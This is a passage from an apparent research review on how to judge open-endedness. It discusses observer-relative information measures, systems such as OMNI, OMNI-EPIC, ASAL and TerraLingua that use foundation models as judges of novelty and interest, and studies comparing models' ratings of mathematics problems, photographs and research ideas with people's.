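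The three groups favoured much the same things. With weights specific to main results, the model ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield in 78.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With weights shared by all three groups, it did so in 75.8 per cent of pairs, keeping 91 per cent of the advantage over chance. The shared weights kept 99 per cent of the advantage for the curated lists and 98 per cent for the named theorems. Algebraists and probabilists showed no distinct tastes on these features, although individual authors did.

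Gangloff calls agreement within one culture "intersubjectivity" because mathematicians may have learned to value the same things. All of his evaluators are human, and he measured what they select, not what they can predict. Even so, his results suggest that people with similar training might choose similar losses. The results give no reason to expect the same of observers with very different memories and computing budgets.

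### Information for a limited observer

Classical information theory has the same difficulty as the Solomonoff argument, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Two newer measures drop that assumption, and both make the disagreement between observers easier to state.

The older of the two is V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define by means of a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Suppose the observer wants to predict Y and may look at X first. Its remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any rule in V can achieve:

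H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

where f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the outcome y after seeing x. The usable information that X provides about Y is the reduction in loss from looking at it, compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is Shannon's mutual information, so *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure.

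By Shannon's measure, an intercepted encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as its decrypted text does, provided the public key is known. If V contains only the rules a reader of ordinary language could apply, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no computation on data can add information about anything else.

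Let X be the history of the first t artifacts and Y a later artifact. Under logarithmic loss, a system is learnable to an observer who always uses the best rule in V if the usable information X provides about Y keeps growing with t. A real observer would do worse because it has to find the best rule while it watches. Xu and colleagues also prove that adding rules to V never increases the loss. A more capable observer therefore predicts at least as well everywhere in the table. But its judgment of the system depends on how its own losses compare with one another, and these may stay level where a weaker observer's losses rise and fall.

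Their theory also requires that V always leave the observer free to ignore X. Because of this, extra information never hurts on average, although *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that it can hurt in a particular case. The Wikipedia reader with a full memory doesn't have this freedom, because new articles push out old ones regardless of what the reader wants.

Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited observer can learn from what will always look random to it. They call the learnable part epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a given limit on computation. A rough way to measure it is to train a neural network on the data, plot its loss over time, and take the area between the curve and its final level. For static, the curve drops only slightly before it levels off, so static has a lot of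 randomness and almost no epiplexity. The same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, unless the observer has the seed.

Epiplexity also explains why an ideal observer would find nothing new in AlphaZero. The rules of Go and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned next to nothing from millions of games. Finzi and colleagues find this absurd, since the trained network is large and plays better than any human. They make the same point with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can just run the rules, while a limited observer has to learn which moving shapes emerge, such as gliders, and how they collide. The limited observer's model therefore ends up containing more structure than the program that generated the data.

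*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a lot about crises from a deterministic simulator, because the model receives only the price paths and has to learn the patterns in them. If the model also receives the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the same paths can fall sharply.

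## Trained models used as observers

Several research groups have used a trained model as the observer. In some systems the model only observes, and in others its output determines what happens next. Nearly all the groups use the model to judge whether something is new or interesting. They rarely check whether it learns from what it observes, although learnability is half of the definition.

### Inside or outside the system

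The definition assumes an *external observer*, which judges a system but can't influence it, such as the student who reads another laboratory's papers. Hughes and colleagues also describe a *proxy observer*, which sits inside the system and steers it toward things that the external observer will find novel and learnable. A proxy is useful because the external observer is usually a person, who can't look at every candidate. Researchers used to use simple measures as proxies, such as how much an agent's forecast of its own reward changed from one step to the next. Hughes and colleagues suggest using foundation models instead, because they have learned some sense of what people find interesting from human data.

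A system can also observe itself. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which plays against its own policy. Its search finds moves to which the policy had given low probability, and training on those moves improves the policy. They compare this to a person having a series of "Eureka moments", each building on the last. But they call an observer a proxy once the system uses its observations to improve itself, because the observer is then no longer outside the system. By that rule, AlphaGo's self-observer is a proxy. To observe itself without being a proxy, a system would have to judge its own output without using those judgments to improve.

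Self-play fits the form of the definition fairly well. AlphaZero's network has an explicit loss, which measures its error in predicting the winner of the game and the moves that a longer search would choose, and it keeps learning as new games arrive. A language model contains far more information about what interests people, but in the systems described below it doesn't learn in this way, and nobody scores its predictions.

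### What steering costs

A proxy can't provide the independent evaluation expected of an external observer, because it was already used to select the outputs it evaluates at the end.

When a system selects artifacts by a judge's scores, the winner's score tends to overstate its true interest. Suppose each candidate artifact has a true interest v, and the judge gives it a score of v + e, where e is the judge's error. Let v and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the system generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 3.55. Since v and e have the same variance, each contributes half of the score on average, so the winner's true interest averages about 1.77. If the same judge evaluates the winner again and makes the same error, it will give the same score, but a second judge with independent errors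 would give 1.77 on average. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share some of their errors, so the second model's score would fall between these two values on average.

A judge's errors can do more harm when a generator is trained to satisfy the judge than when the judge selects from a fixed pool, because the generator can learn to exploit them. Separately, *TerraLingua* argues that a judge who intervenes can hide what the system would have done on its own and restrict what it produces. However, a judge who never intervenes can't rescue a stalled system, and the best-known proxy observer was designed to steer.

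### OMNI: choosing what to practise

An agent in a rich environment can spend forever on tasks that it can learn but that nobody cares about, such as arranging the same silverware in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tries to prevent this with two filters, one for tasks that the agent can currently learn and one for tasks that people would find interesting.

The first filter uses *learning progress*, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The program tests the agent on the tasks from time to time and adjusts each success rate for what random actions would achieve. It keeps a running average of the results, p_recent, and then a running average of that average, p_gradual, which lags behind. After a reweighting that magnifies changes at low success rates, learning progress is

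|p_recent − p_gradual|.

A large value means that the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it, and either is a reason to practise it. Tasks that the agent has mastered, or can't do at all, have values near zero.

The second filter is a language model. Its prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks the agent already does well, and includes a few examples of choosing interesting tasks. The model then labels each of the other tasks interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, so if two tasks have equal learning progress and the model labels only one of them boring, the agent practises the other a thousand times as often.

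Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments:

- Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. They kept 15 of the original tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting wood a given number of times. They also added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. GPT-3 was the judge.
- BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, with 1,364 tasks. Here GPT-4 was the judge.
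- AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. GPT-4 invented the tasks itself and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them.

The experiments compared OMNI with two baselines, one that chose tasks uniformly at random and one that used learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60 per cent in the kitchen.

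| | Uniform | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring Crafter tasks, although they hardly practised them. This is presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood once can also do it seven times.

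These are large improvements, but they are weaker evidence about human interest than the name OMNI ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness") suggests. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues themselves decided which tasks were interesting. OMNI did almost as well with GPT-3 as with an oracle for interestingness, which shows that GPT-3 could recognise "collect seven wood" as a repeat of "collect wood". In further tests OMNI also handled synonyms ("gather wood") and two tasks joined by "and", which are likewise cases on which people would agree.

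The kitchen experiment doesn't separate the ability to pick interesting tasks from the ability to pick feasible ones. Both baselines drew their tasks from random combinations of conditions, such as a broken egg, a potato in the sink and sliced bread, and most of these were too hard. OMNI's tasks came from GPT-4, which proposed easier ones such as picking up the knife, so OMNI's lead reflects both abilities.

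Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop pathologies once something optimises against it. There was little such pressure in Crafter and BabyAI, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent gained nothing from a favourable judgement by the model. They warn that fine-tuning a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting might eventually make the model's judgements unreliable, and they propose correcting the model with new human feedback as often as necessary.

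OMNI's learning progress measures whether the *agent* is getting better at a task, while learnability in the definition requires the *observer* to get better at predicting artifacts. OMNI's language model, which seems to cover the definition's other half, novelty, receives the agent's history only as lists in its prompt: the tasks that the agent does well and, in the kitchen, those that it has tried and can't do yet. The model judges or proposes tasks from these lists, but nothing in OMNI measures whether a longer history would help it predict later tasks.

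### OMNI-EPIC: writing the environment too

OMNI could only choose tasks that its environments already allowed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write new environments as Python code for a physics simulator. The system repeats the following cycle:

1. The program picks a task at random from an archive of learned and failed tasks and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and proposes a new one.
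2. A language model writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
3. A second interest check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards the task if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what an earlier robot had learned on the closest completed task.
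5. The success test decides whether the robot has learned the task. If not, the language model revises the environment. After a set number of failures the task goes into the archive as failed.

The second interest check is there because the whole archive doesn't fit into the model's input. Faldor and colleagues compare it to the way researchers get an idea from a handful of papers and then search the literature to see if anyone has had it before.

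In a run of 200 cycles, the training was skipped and the robot was assumed to master every task. None of the three starting tasks contained a moving object, but the system created tasks with moving platforms, moving targets, and buttons and levers. It also produced clusters of similar tasks, such as fetching an object outdoors, through connected rooms, or from another level.

They then did five shorter runs with real training. In the run they illustrate, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second interest check rejected 1. The system used these results sensibly when proposing new tasks. After robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, it proposed a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, it left boxes out of later platform tasks.

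The second check rejected one of 23 tasks in that run, so it seems to have done little, perhaps because the generator had already been instructed to be interesting. The success test matters more because it determines what the archive records as learned. Fifty people watched the robots and agreed with the test's judgements 72.7 per cent of the time. If the people were right, the test was wrong in more than a quarter of those cases. Errors in the archive affect which tasks come next.

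Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no interest prompts or interest check. The full system did significantly better than both on two measures, one of which was diversity. To measure diversity, they used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to place every task on a two-dimensional map, and counted how many cells each version filled. However, they ran each version only three times. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of the full system beat every run of a control, an exact one-sided test would give p = 0.05.

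For the second measure, Faldor and colleagues extended a count from POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. A task counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard, the agent eventually solves it, and a language model rates it as interesting given the tasks already solved. The count kept rising for as long as they could run the system, which they call a new high-water mark for the field. But a language model's ratings both guided the search and determined the score, so the calculation above applies, and the version without interest prompts was at a disadvantage from the start. The diversity result is less circular, although a map of text embeddings is not neutral either.

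OMNI-EPIC divides the observer's work much as OMNI does. Its fourth step comes closer to learnability, because a robot that has practised earlier tasks should find later ones easier. Comparing such robots with others trained from scratch would test whether a longer history helps when the observer is the robot, but not when it is the language model or a person.

### ASAL: an image model ranks artificial worlds

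In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of foundation model to judge images. Their system, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), relies on CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the more alike two images are by CLIP's measure, the more similar their lists. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the subjectivity of open-endedness into the choice of representation, which "embodies the observer".

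Let x_T be the frame that a simulation shows at time T, f(x_T) CLIP's list of numbers for it, and ⟨ , ⟩ the similarity between two lists. The open-endedness score is

E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨f(x_T), f(x_T′)⟩ ].

For each frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame and records their similarity, then averages these values over the frames. A low average means that the simulation keeps producing frames unlike earlier ones, so ASAL looks for the simulation with the lowest average. A simulation that freezes or repeats a short cycle soon shows only exact copies of earlier frames. With lists scaled to length 1, those copies have a similarity of 1, the worst possible value.

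Kumar and colleagues applied the score to relatives of Conway's Game of Life. In these cellular automata, a cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 situations, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough to try them all. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps on a 64-by-64 grid from 256 random starting patterns, and sampled 32 time steps for the score.

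The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent of the 262,144 rules. This is reassuring because people have found it the most absorbing automaton, but the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules, so thousands may have ranked above it. The highest-ranked rules produced shifting patterns that neither died down nor exploded. Kumar and colleagues argue that novelty to CLIP is also novelty to a human viewer because CLIP's representation resembles a person's, but the ranking alone doesn't test this claim.

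The score depends heavily on how frames are represented. If it used raw pixels, with +1 for a live cell and −1 for a dead one, two frames of random static would agree on about half their cells. Their similarity would be close to 0, so static would score as highly open-ended. CLIP probably gives all frames of static much the same numbers, just as a person would see them as alike, so static would not score highly.

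Kumar and colleagues compared CLIP with raw pixels and with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. They used ASAL's search for a set of simulations that differ from one another, and did not make the comparison for the open-endedness score. The simulations were Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, and Boids, a model of flocking birds. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kinds of diversity that people notice, and both seemed clearly better than pixels. Kumar and colleagues judged this by eye from pictures of the results, without a panel of viewers or a numerical measure of agreement with people.

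CLIP's role depends on what counts as the system. It is external to each automaton because it never interferes with a running one, but it is a proxy observer within the search because it determines which automata the search returns.

As for the definition, CLIP is frozen and can't learn from the sequence, so ASAL doesn't test learnability. What ASAL measures is also closer to the simple novelty of Sigaud and colleagues, something new again and again, than to the prediction-based version. To see the difference, imagine an observer that remembers every frame and expects the next one to look like one of them. Its loss is

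ℓ(t,T) = 1 − max over T′ ≤ t of ⟨f(x_T), f(x_T′)⟩.

ASAL's score is then 1 minus the average of ℓ(T − 1, T), the loss on the next frame. The score doesn't include the other losses in the table, which reflect novelty and learnability.

Two hypothetical simulations of 32 frames show how ASAL's score can disagree with the definition by Hughes and colleagues when CLIP is the observer. In the first, CLIP's vector rotates by 5 degrees per frame, always in the same direction. The loss is 1 − cos(5° × (T − t)), which rises along the rows of the table and falls down the columns, so the simulation is both novel and learnable over those frames. Yet each frame has a similarity of cos 5°, or 0.996, to the one before, so ASAL would rank the simulation barely above one that never changes. In the second, the vectors for all 32 frames are at right angles to one another, with similarity 0, so ASAL would give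 the simulation an excellent score. But the loss is 1 everywhere in the table, so the simulation is neither novel nor learnable to this observer. A smarter observer might find a pattern in it, but CLIP cannot search for one.

### An anthropologist outside the loop

*TerraLingua* uses a fully external observer, which the researchers call the "AI Anthropologist". The agents it observes are language models that gather food, live for at most 100 time steps and leave one another written notes. The agents run on a version of DeepSeek, while the observer consists of two Claude models and works only from the logs. The agents never see the observer's scores, so they can't aim for them.

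The Anthropologist scores the novelty of each new artifact from 0 (redundant) to 5 after reading it alongside a list of all earlier artifacts and their scores. The researchers average five attempts. A first note saying "Hello, I'm alive!" got 5. An offer to trade or cooperate at step 1 got 1, and a reminder to record hazards near food got 0.4, but a dying agent's farewell at step 208 got 4.2. Most artifacts got 0. In the standard condition, called Core, 0.21 per cent scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06 per cent in Abundance, where food was plentiful, and 0.98 per cent in Artifact Cost, where writing a note used energy.

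The Anthropologist also reconstructs each artifact's ancestry. It reads what the artifact's author could see and remember at the time, and identifies which earlier artifacts influenced the new one. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts in Core and 102 in Abundance. Abundance therefore had less accumulation despite its greater novelty, which is why the researchers do not judge open-endedness by novelty alone.

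The Inert condition can serve as a check on the ancestry measure. Agents could write artifacts, but nobody could read them afterwards, and the longest chains still averaged 51. The researchers suggest that ideas may have passed through messages and the agents' own memories, but the Anthropologist may also infer descent where two agents had the same obvious idea. The gap between 175 and 51 is therefore better evidence of accumulation than the 175 alone.

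The researchers developed their categories and rating scales on early runs, then kept them unchanged for the remaining runs. This is the compromise suggested earlier in reply to Stepney and Hickinbotham.

Of the systems described here, TerraLingua comes closest to covering both halves of the definition. Its novelty score compares each artifact with the full history. Ancestry is indirect evidence of learnability, because artifacts that build on earlier ones should be easier to predict for a reader who knows the earlier ones. But the Anthropologist explains where each artifact came from after seeing it and never predicts one in advance, which would be much harder.

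### Judges that see no history

Many recent studies use a language model to judge novelty without any sequence. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual ideas from text-only models, counts an idea as novel if it avoids what is obvious or common for the task. The judge in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) must choose which of two answers uses tools more inventively, with no ties and no explanation. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) has a judge rate five proposed uses for an everyday object from 1 to 5, and impossible uses don't count.

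These judges compare an answer with what most people would say, or with one rival answer, not with the system's earlier answers. A system that gave the same clever use for a brick a hundred times could get the top score each time. Such ratings may measure creativity well, but they implement neither half of the definition.

A language model's verdicts on novelty may also depend on how researchers word the question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) examines how unstable these verdicts are. In its experiments, a model reads two research ideas and picks the novel one. With one prompt, the model has to identify which idea reviewers for a leading AI conference judged to be novel. Another prompt doesn't mention reviewers, and the model has to pick the idea that is novel. A researcher who wants a stand-in for human observers presumably needs the first prompt, because it elicits a prediction of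 other people's opinion, but someone who wants to know what is novel to the model needs the second.

### Asking the observer to predict

Hughes and colleagues list three practical ways to assess open-endedness. Researchers can ask people how novel and learnable the artifacts are, ask a language model the same questions, or train a separate model on the artifacts as they arrive and track its errors. Only the third method measures the losses in the definition, but the systems above mostly use some form of the second.

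A language model could also provide those losses. An experimenter would show it the first t artifacts, have it predict a later artifact T, and score the prediction with a loss function fixed in advance, then repeat this for many values of t and T. A run of 1,000 artifacts has 499,500 such pairs, but a random sample would be enough. Choosing the loss function is harder, because comparing meanings instead of wording requires another judge, which can make its own errors.

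TerraLingua would be a good place to start because its logs are public. If the long chains of descent in Core are real, reading more of the earlier notes should improve the model's predictions more in Core than in Inert.

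## How closely models' judgement of interest matches people's

OMNI and ASAL assume that a model trained on human data judges interest or novelty much as people do, and can therefore stand in for a human observer. A direct way to test this is to have people and models rate the same things.

Researchers have compared models' and people's ratings of how interesting mathematics problems, photographs, board games, stories and research ideas are. These ratings give evidence about the choice of loss in the definition by Hughes and colleagues, although they don't measure the losses themselves. If a model and a person rate the same things as interesting, their judgements probably depend on the same features.

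### Eighteen mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online who had studied some college mathematics. Each person saw ten problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated from 0 to 100 how interesting and how difficult it was. Twelve language models from five families received similar instructions and answered 20 times per problem.

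There were only 18 problems. Eight came from American school competitions, and eight were handwritten variants of these. One problem, for example, involves counting backward from 100 by sevens, and its variant asks for the 5th number instead of the 10th. The last two were controls: a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", which everyone should find boring.

Mishra and colleagues averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's averages explained by a straight-line fit to the model's averages. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models, with the Mistral family at the top. When they split the people at random into two halves, the R² between the halves was 0.72.

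The best models therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as one half of the sample predicted the other. They were still below the highest possible score, because averages from half the sample are noisier than averages from all of it. An R² of 0.72 is a correlation of 0.85, so with the standard correction for sample size, the reliability of the full averages is 2 × 0.85 / (1 + 0.85), or 0.92. A perfect judge of what such people find interesting on average would get an R² of about 0.92.

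Eighteen problems are too few to show which model is best. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval around an R² of 0.78 runs from 0.50 to 0.91, and the one around 0.48 runs from 0.11 to 0.77. These intervals are too narrow, because a problem and its variant are hardly independent. The easy control, 28 + 13, also raises every model's correlation with people's ratings. If a model's ratings of the other 17 problems had nothing to do with people's, but both put 28 + 13 four standard deviations below the rest, the correlation would still be 0.47. The study is good evidence that models can tell a dull school problem from a decent one, but weak evidence about finer distinctions.

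### The spread of opinion

Averages hide disagreement. If half the people rate a problem 20 and the other half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 has the average exactly right and resembles nobody. Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the ratings in one set would have to move along the scale to become the other set. For two sets of n ratings, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

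W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th lowest ratings in the two sets. In the example, every rating is 30 points from 50, so W = 30.

The table gives W between each model's ratings and people's, averaged over the problems. Its last column shows how closely each rater's interest ratings follow the same rater's difficulty ratings.

| Rater | Distance from people's ratings (W) | R² between interest and difficulty |
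|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (between halves) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B | 18.1 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 19.8 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Only Mistral 7B, the smallest of the models, came close to the human figure. Some of the distance may come from a uniform shift in ratings rather than a difference in spread. A model that rated everything exactly 20 points higher than people would have a perfect R² and a W of 20. Asking one model a question 20 times is also more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people, so a narrow spread is a defect if the model stands in for a group, but not necessarily if it stands in for one person.

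Mixing models helped. The best of all possible combinations of two or more was three Mistral models with o3, at 9.07. The result was similar, at 9.13, when the researchers chose the combination on some problems and tested it on others. Combining GPT-5 with o3 gave 20.6, no real improvement on either alone.

The evidence on *why* problems are interesting comes from 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, and for every reason their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers per reason. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people and models are generally misaligned on reasons, but much of this may again be due to the narrow spread of the models' answers. The contestants also rated Olympiad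 problems, but most problems received only one or two ratings, too few for a problem-by-problem comparison with a model's ratings.

### When interest means difficulty

People can find a hard problem tedious or an easy one charming, so their difficulty ratings only partly predict their interest ratings. Across the 63 participants, the R² between each person's two sets of ratings averaged 0.47. It was 0.96 for o3, whose interest ratings therefore add almost no information to its difficulty ratings. It was at least 0.90 for the other three models that the researchers class as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

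In the terms of the definition, such a model has a different loss from most people, one that depends on how hard a problem is. The Olympiad contestants most often called a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution was elegant, or it needed no sophisticated techniques. A loss based on difficulty would not reflect the first two reasons unless elegant problems happened to be hard, and it might count the third against a problem. A program that used o3's interest ratings to choose what to work on next would in effect choose the hardest problem available.

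The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each person rates a problem only once, and the noise in single ratings weakens any correlation between them. A model answers 20 times per problem, so much of its noise cancels out. Noise multiplies the true R² by the reliability of each rating. If people's single ratings had a reliability of 0.72, a true R² of 0.90 would appear as 0.47 (0.90 × 0.72 × 0.72), so noise alone could produce the whole gap.

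Most of the Mistral models matched people's average ratings well on interest and poorly on difficulty, while most other families did better on difficulty. This suggests that people's average ratings of interest and difficulty are not nearly the same. If they were, a model whose own two ratings nearly coincide could not match one and miss the other. The gap is probably real, but smaller than the figures of 0.47 and 0.96 suggest.

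### Where people disagree

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, used a larger sample of 1,000 everyday photographs from the website Flickr. They first asked people and GPT-4o whether each photograph was interesting. Nearly all the answers were yes, so they made 2,500 pairs and asked five people which photograph in each pair was more interesting. GPT-4o chose the same photograph as the majority in 66.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 73.8 per cent where at least four of the five people agreed, and 56.5 per cent where they were more evenly divided.

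These percentages leave out the 36 per cent of pairs in which GPT-4o chose the second photograph regardless of order. For those pairs, it agreed with the majority in exactly one of the two orders. Agreement over all pairs and both orders is therefore 0.64 × 66.2 + 0.36 × 50, or about 60 per cent. The people were paid one cent per answer, so they may not have been ideal judges either.

A study with many more people per item found the same weakness. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", with 25 people judging each item. It compared these judgements with scores from language models, reward models (trained to predict what people prefer) and models prompted to act as judges. All three kinds of score matched people's judgements less closely on answers that people disagreed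 about, and on answers that people rated as about equally good.

Part of that drop occurs because the answers are closer in quality, which lowers the correlation even if the judge is as good as before. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error of equal variance. Its correlation with quality is then √(1/2), or 0.71. If researchers keep only answers of similar quality, and the variance of quality falls to a quarter, the correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45. Correlating the ratings of one half of the 25 raters with those of the other half on the same answers would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

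The "hivemind" of the title refers to what models write. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 requests 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, nearly every model wrote that time is a river or a weaver. People also compare time to a river, and the scores for unrelated answers don't show how much people would repeat one another.

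Still, models that produce similar text may well make similar judgements. In the mathematics study, the average correlation among the three OpenAI models' interest ratings was 0.95. If several such models rate an artifact as interesting, their ratings are closer to a single judgement than to several independent ones.

### Whether a research idea is new

Novelty might be easier for models to judge than interest, because they can compare an idea with published work. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested models' judgement of novelty on 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The study used only papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models were given a summary of each idea and the abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, and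 scored the ideas mostly 3 or 4. GPT-5 and o3 came closest to the reviewers' scores, with an average error of 0.93 points.

An error of less than a point sounds tolerable, but it is worse than no judgement at all. Among the 277 ideas in the test set, the scores from 1 to 5 occurred 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 times. A judge that read nothing and always answered 3 would have an average error of

(2 × 15 + 60 + 81 + 2 × 34) / 277 = 0.86

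and would beat all seven models. On the study's main measure, macro-F1, a judge gets credit at each of the five levels for finding the ideas that belong there and for leaving out the rest, and a perfect judge scores 100. GPT-5 had the highest result, 17.2. Random guessing in the same proportions as the reviewers' scores would get about 20.

Newer models did no better. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, ran the test on six more, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best score was 17.1. They attribute the low scores to a tendency to answer "medium" and argue that the models contain more relevant information than their scores show, since their written reasons include most of the reviewers' arguments. To extract this information, they trained a simple classifier on the internal states of open models at the end of their reasoning. It scored between 20.0 and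 25.2, which is better than prompting but at best slightly above random guessing.

The models must be putting many ideas in the wrong order, as well as avoiding extreme scores. If avoiding extremes were the only problem, even a judge that gave 3 to everything that deserved 3 or less and 4 to the rest would have a macro-F1 of about 30 and an average error of 0.45.

Experts often disagree about how novel an idea is. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) uses 98 research ideas, each rated from 1 to 10 by several experts. Two experts gave the same score 19.6 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1 per cent of the time. An automatic novelty measure had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average, about the level of agreement between pairs of experts. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes a model judge whose agreement with experts on 98 ideas was only 0.008 below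 a human reference figure. However, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from −0.30 to +0.25, and the researchers had used the same ideas to tune the judge. Matching a typical expert is an easy standard to meet when experts differ this much, and the benchmark from ICLR is harder partly because it excludes the papers that divided reviewers.

### A taste for the predictable

Studies of creative writing have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model rated stories on 11 dimensions without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11, and it gave every machine-written story full marks for originality. But *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that expert writers tended to prefer the passage that a model judge had scored higher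 for novelty. Each additional point of difference in the judge's scores multiplied the odds of that preference by 1.88.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence for a "familiarity bias", in which model judges favour text that they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. An observer with this bias would mark an artifact down for being hard to predict, which is also what makes it novel. However, improbable text is often defective, so even a judge with good taste would sometimes prefer predictable text. A fair test for this bias therefore has to compare texts of equal quality.

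### Leaving familiar ground

School problems, holiday photographs and conference papers all closely resemble items in the models' training data. An open-ended system has to move away from such things to stay novel. Agreement between models and people on familiar items doesn't guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones, because two ways of judging can give the same results for one range of items and different results outside it.

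As a made-up example, suppose a problem's difficulty d runs from 0 to 100. People's interest follows the curve d(100 − d)/25, rising until d = 50 and then falling as the problems become too hard for them. The model's interest rating is d. On problems spread evenly between 0 and 50, the R² between the two is 0.94, higher than for any model in the mathematics study. Between 50 and 100 it is again 0.94, but the correlation is negative, and the model ranks the problems in the reverse of people's order. Testing more problems from the easier half would not reveal this reversal.

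Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, threw out the invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate how interesting 24 of the rest were. People found them fairly interesting, with averages around 60 out of 100. But even the best match between a model's ratings and people's was a correlation of only 0.336 (R² = 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The models that had agreed best with people on the human-written problems did no better on the new ones. With only 24 problems, a moderate correlation remains possible, and the set had no trivial problems like 28 + 13, on which it is easier for a model to agree with people. Still, these were ordinary competition problems, and having models write them was enough to make the earlier agreement unreliable.

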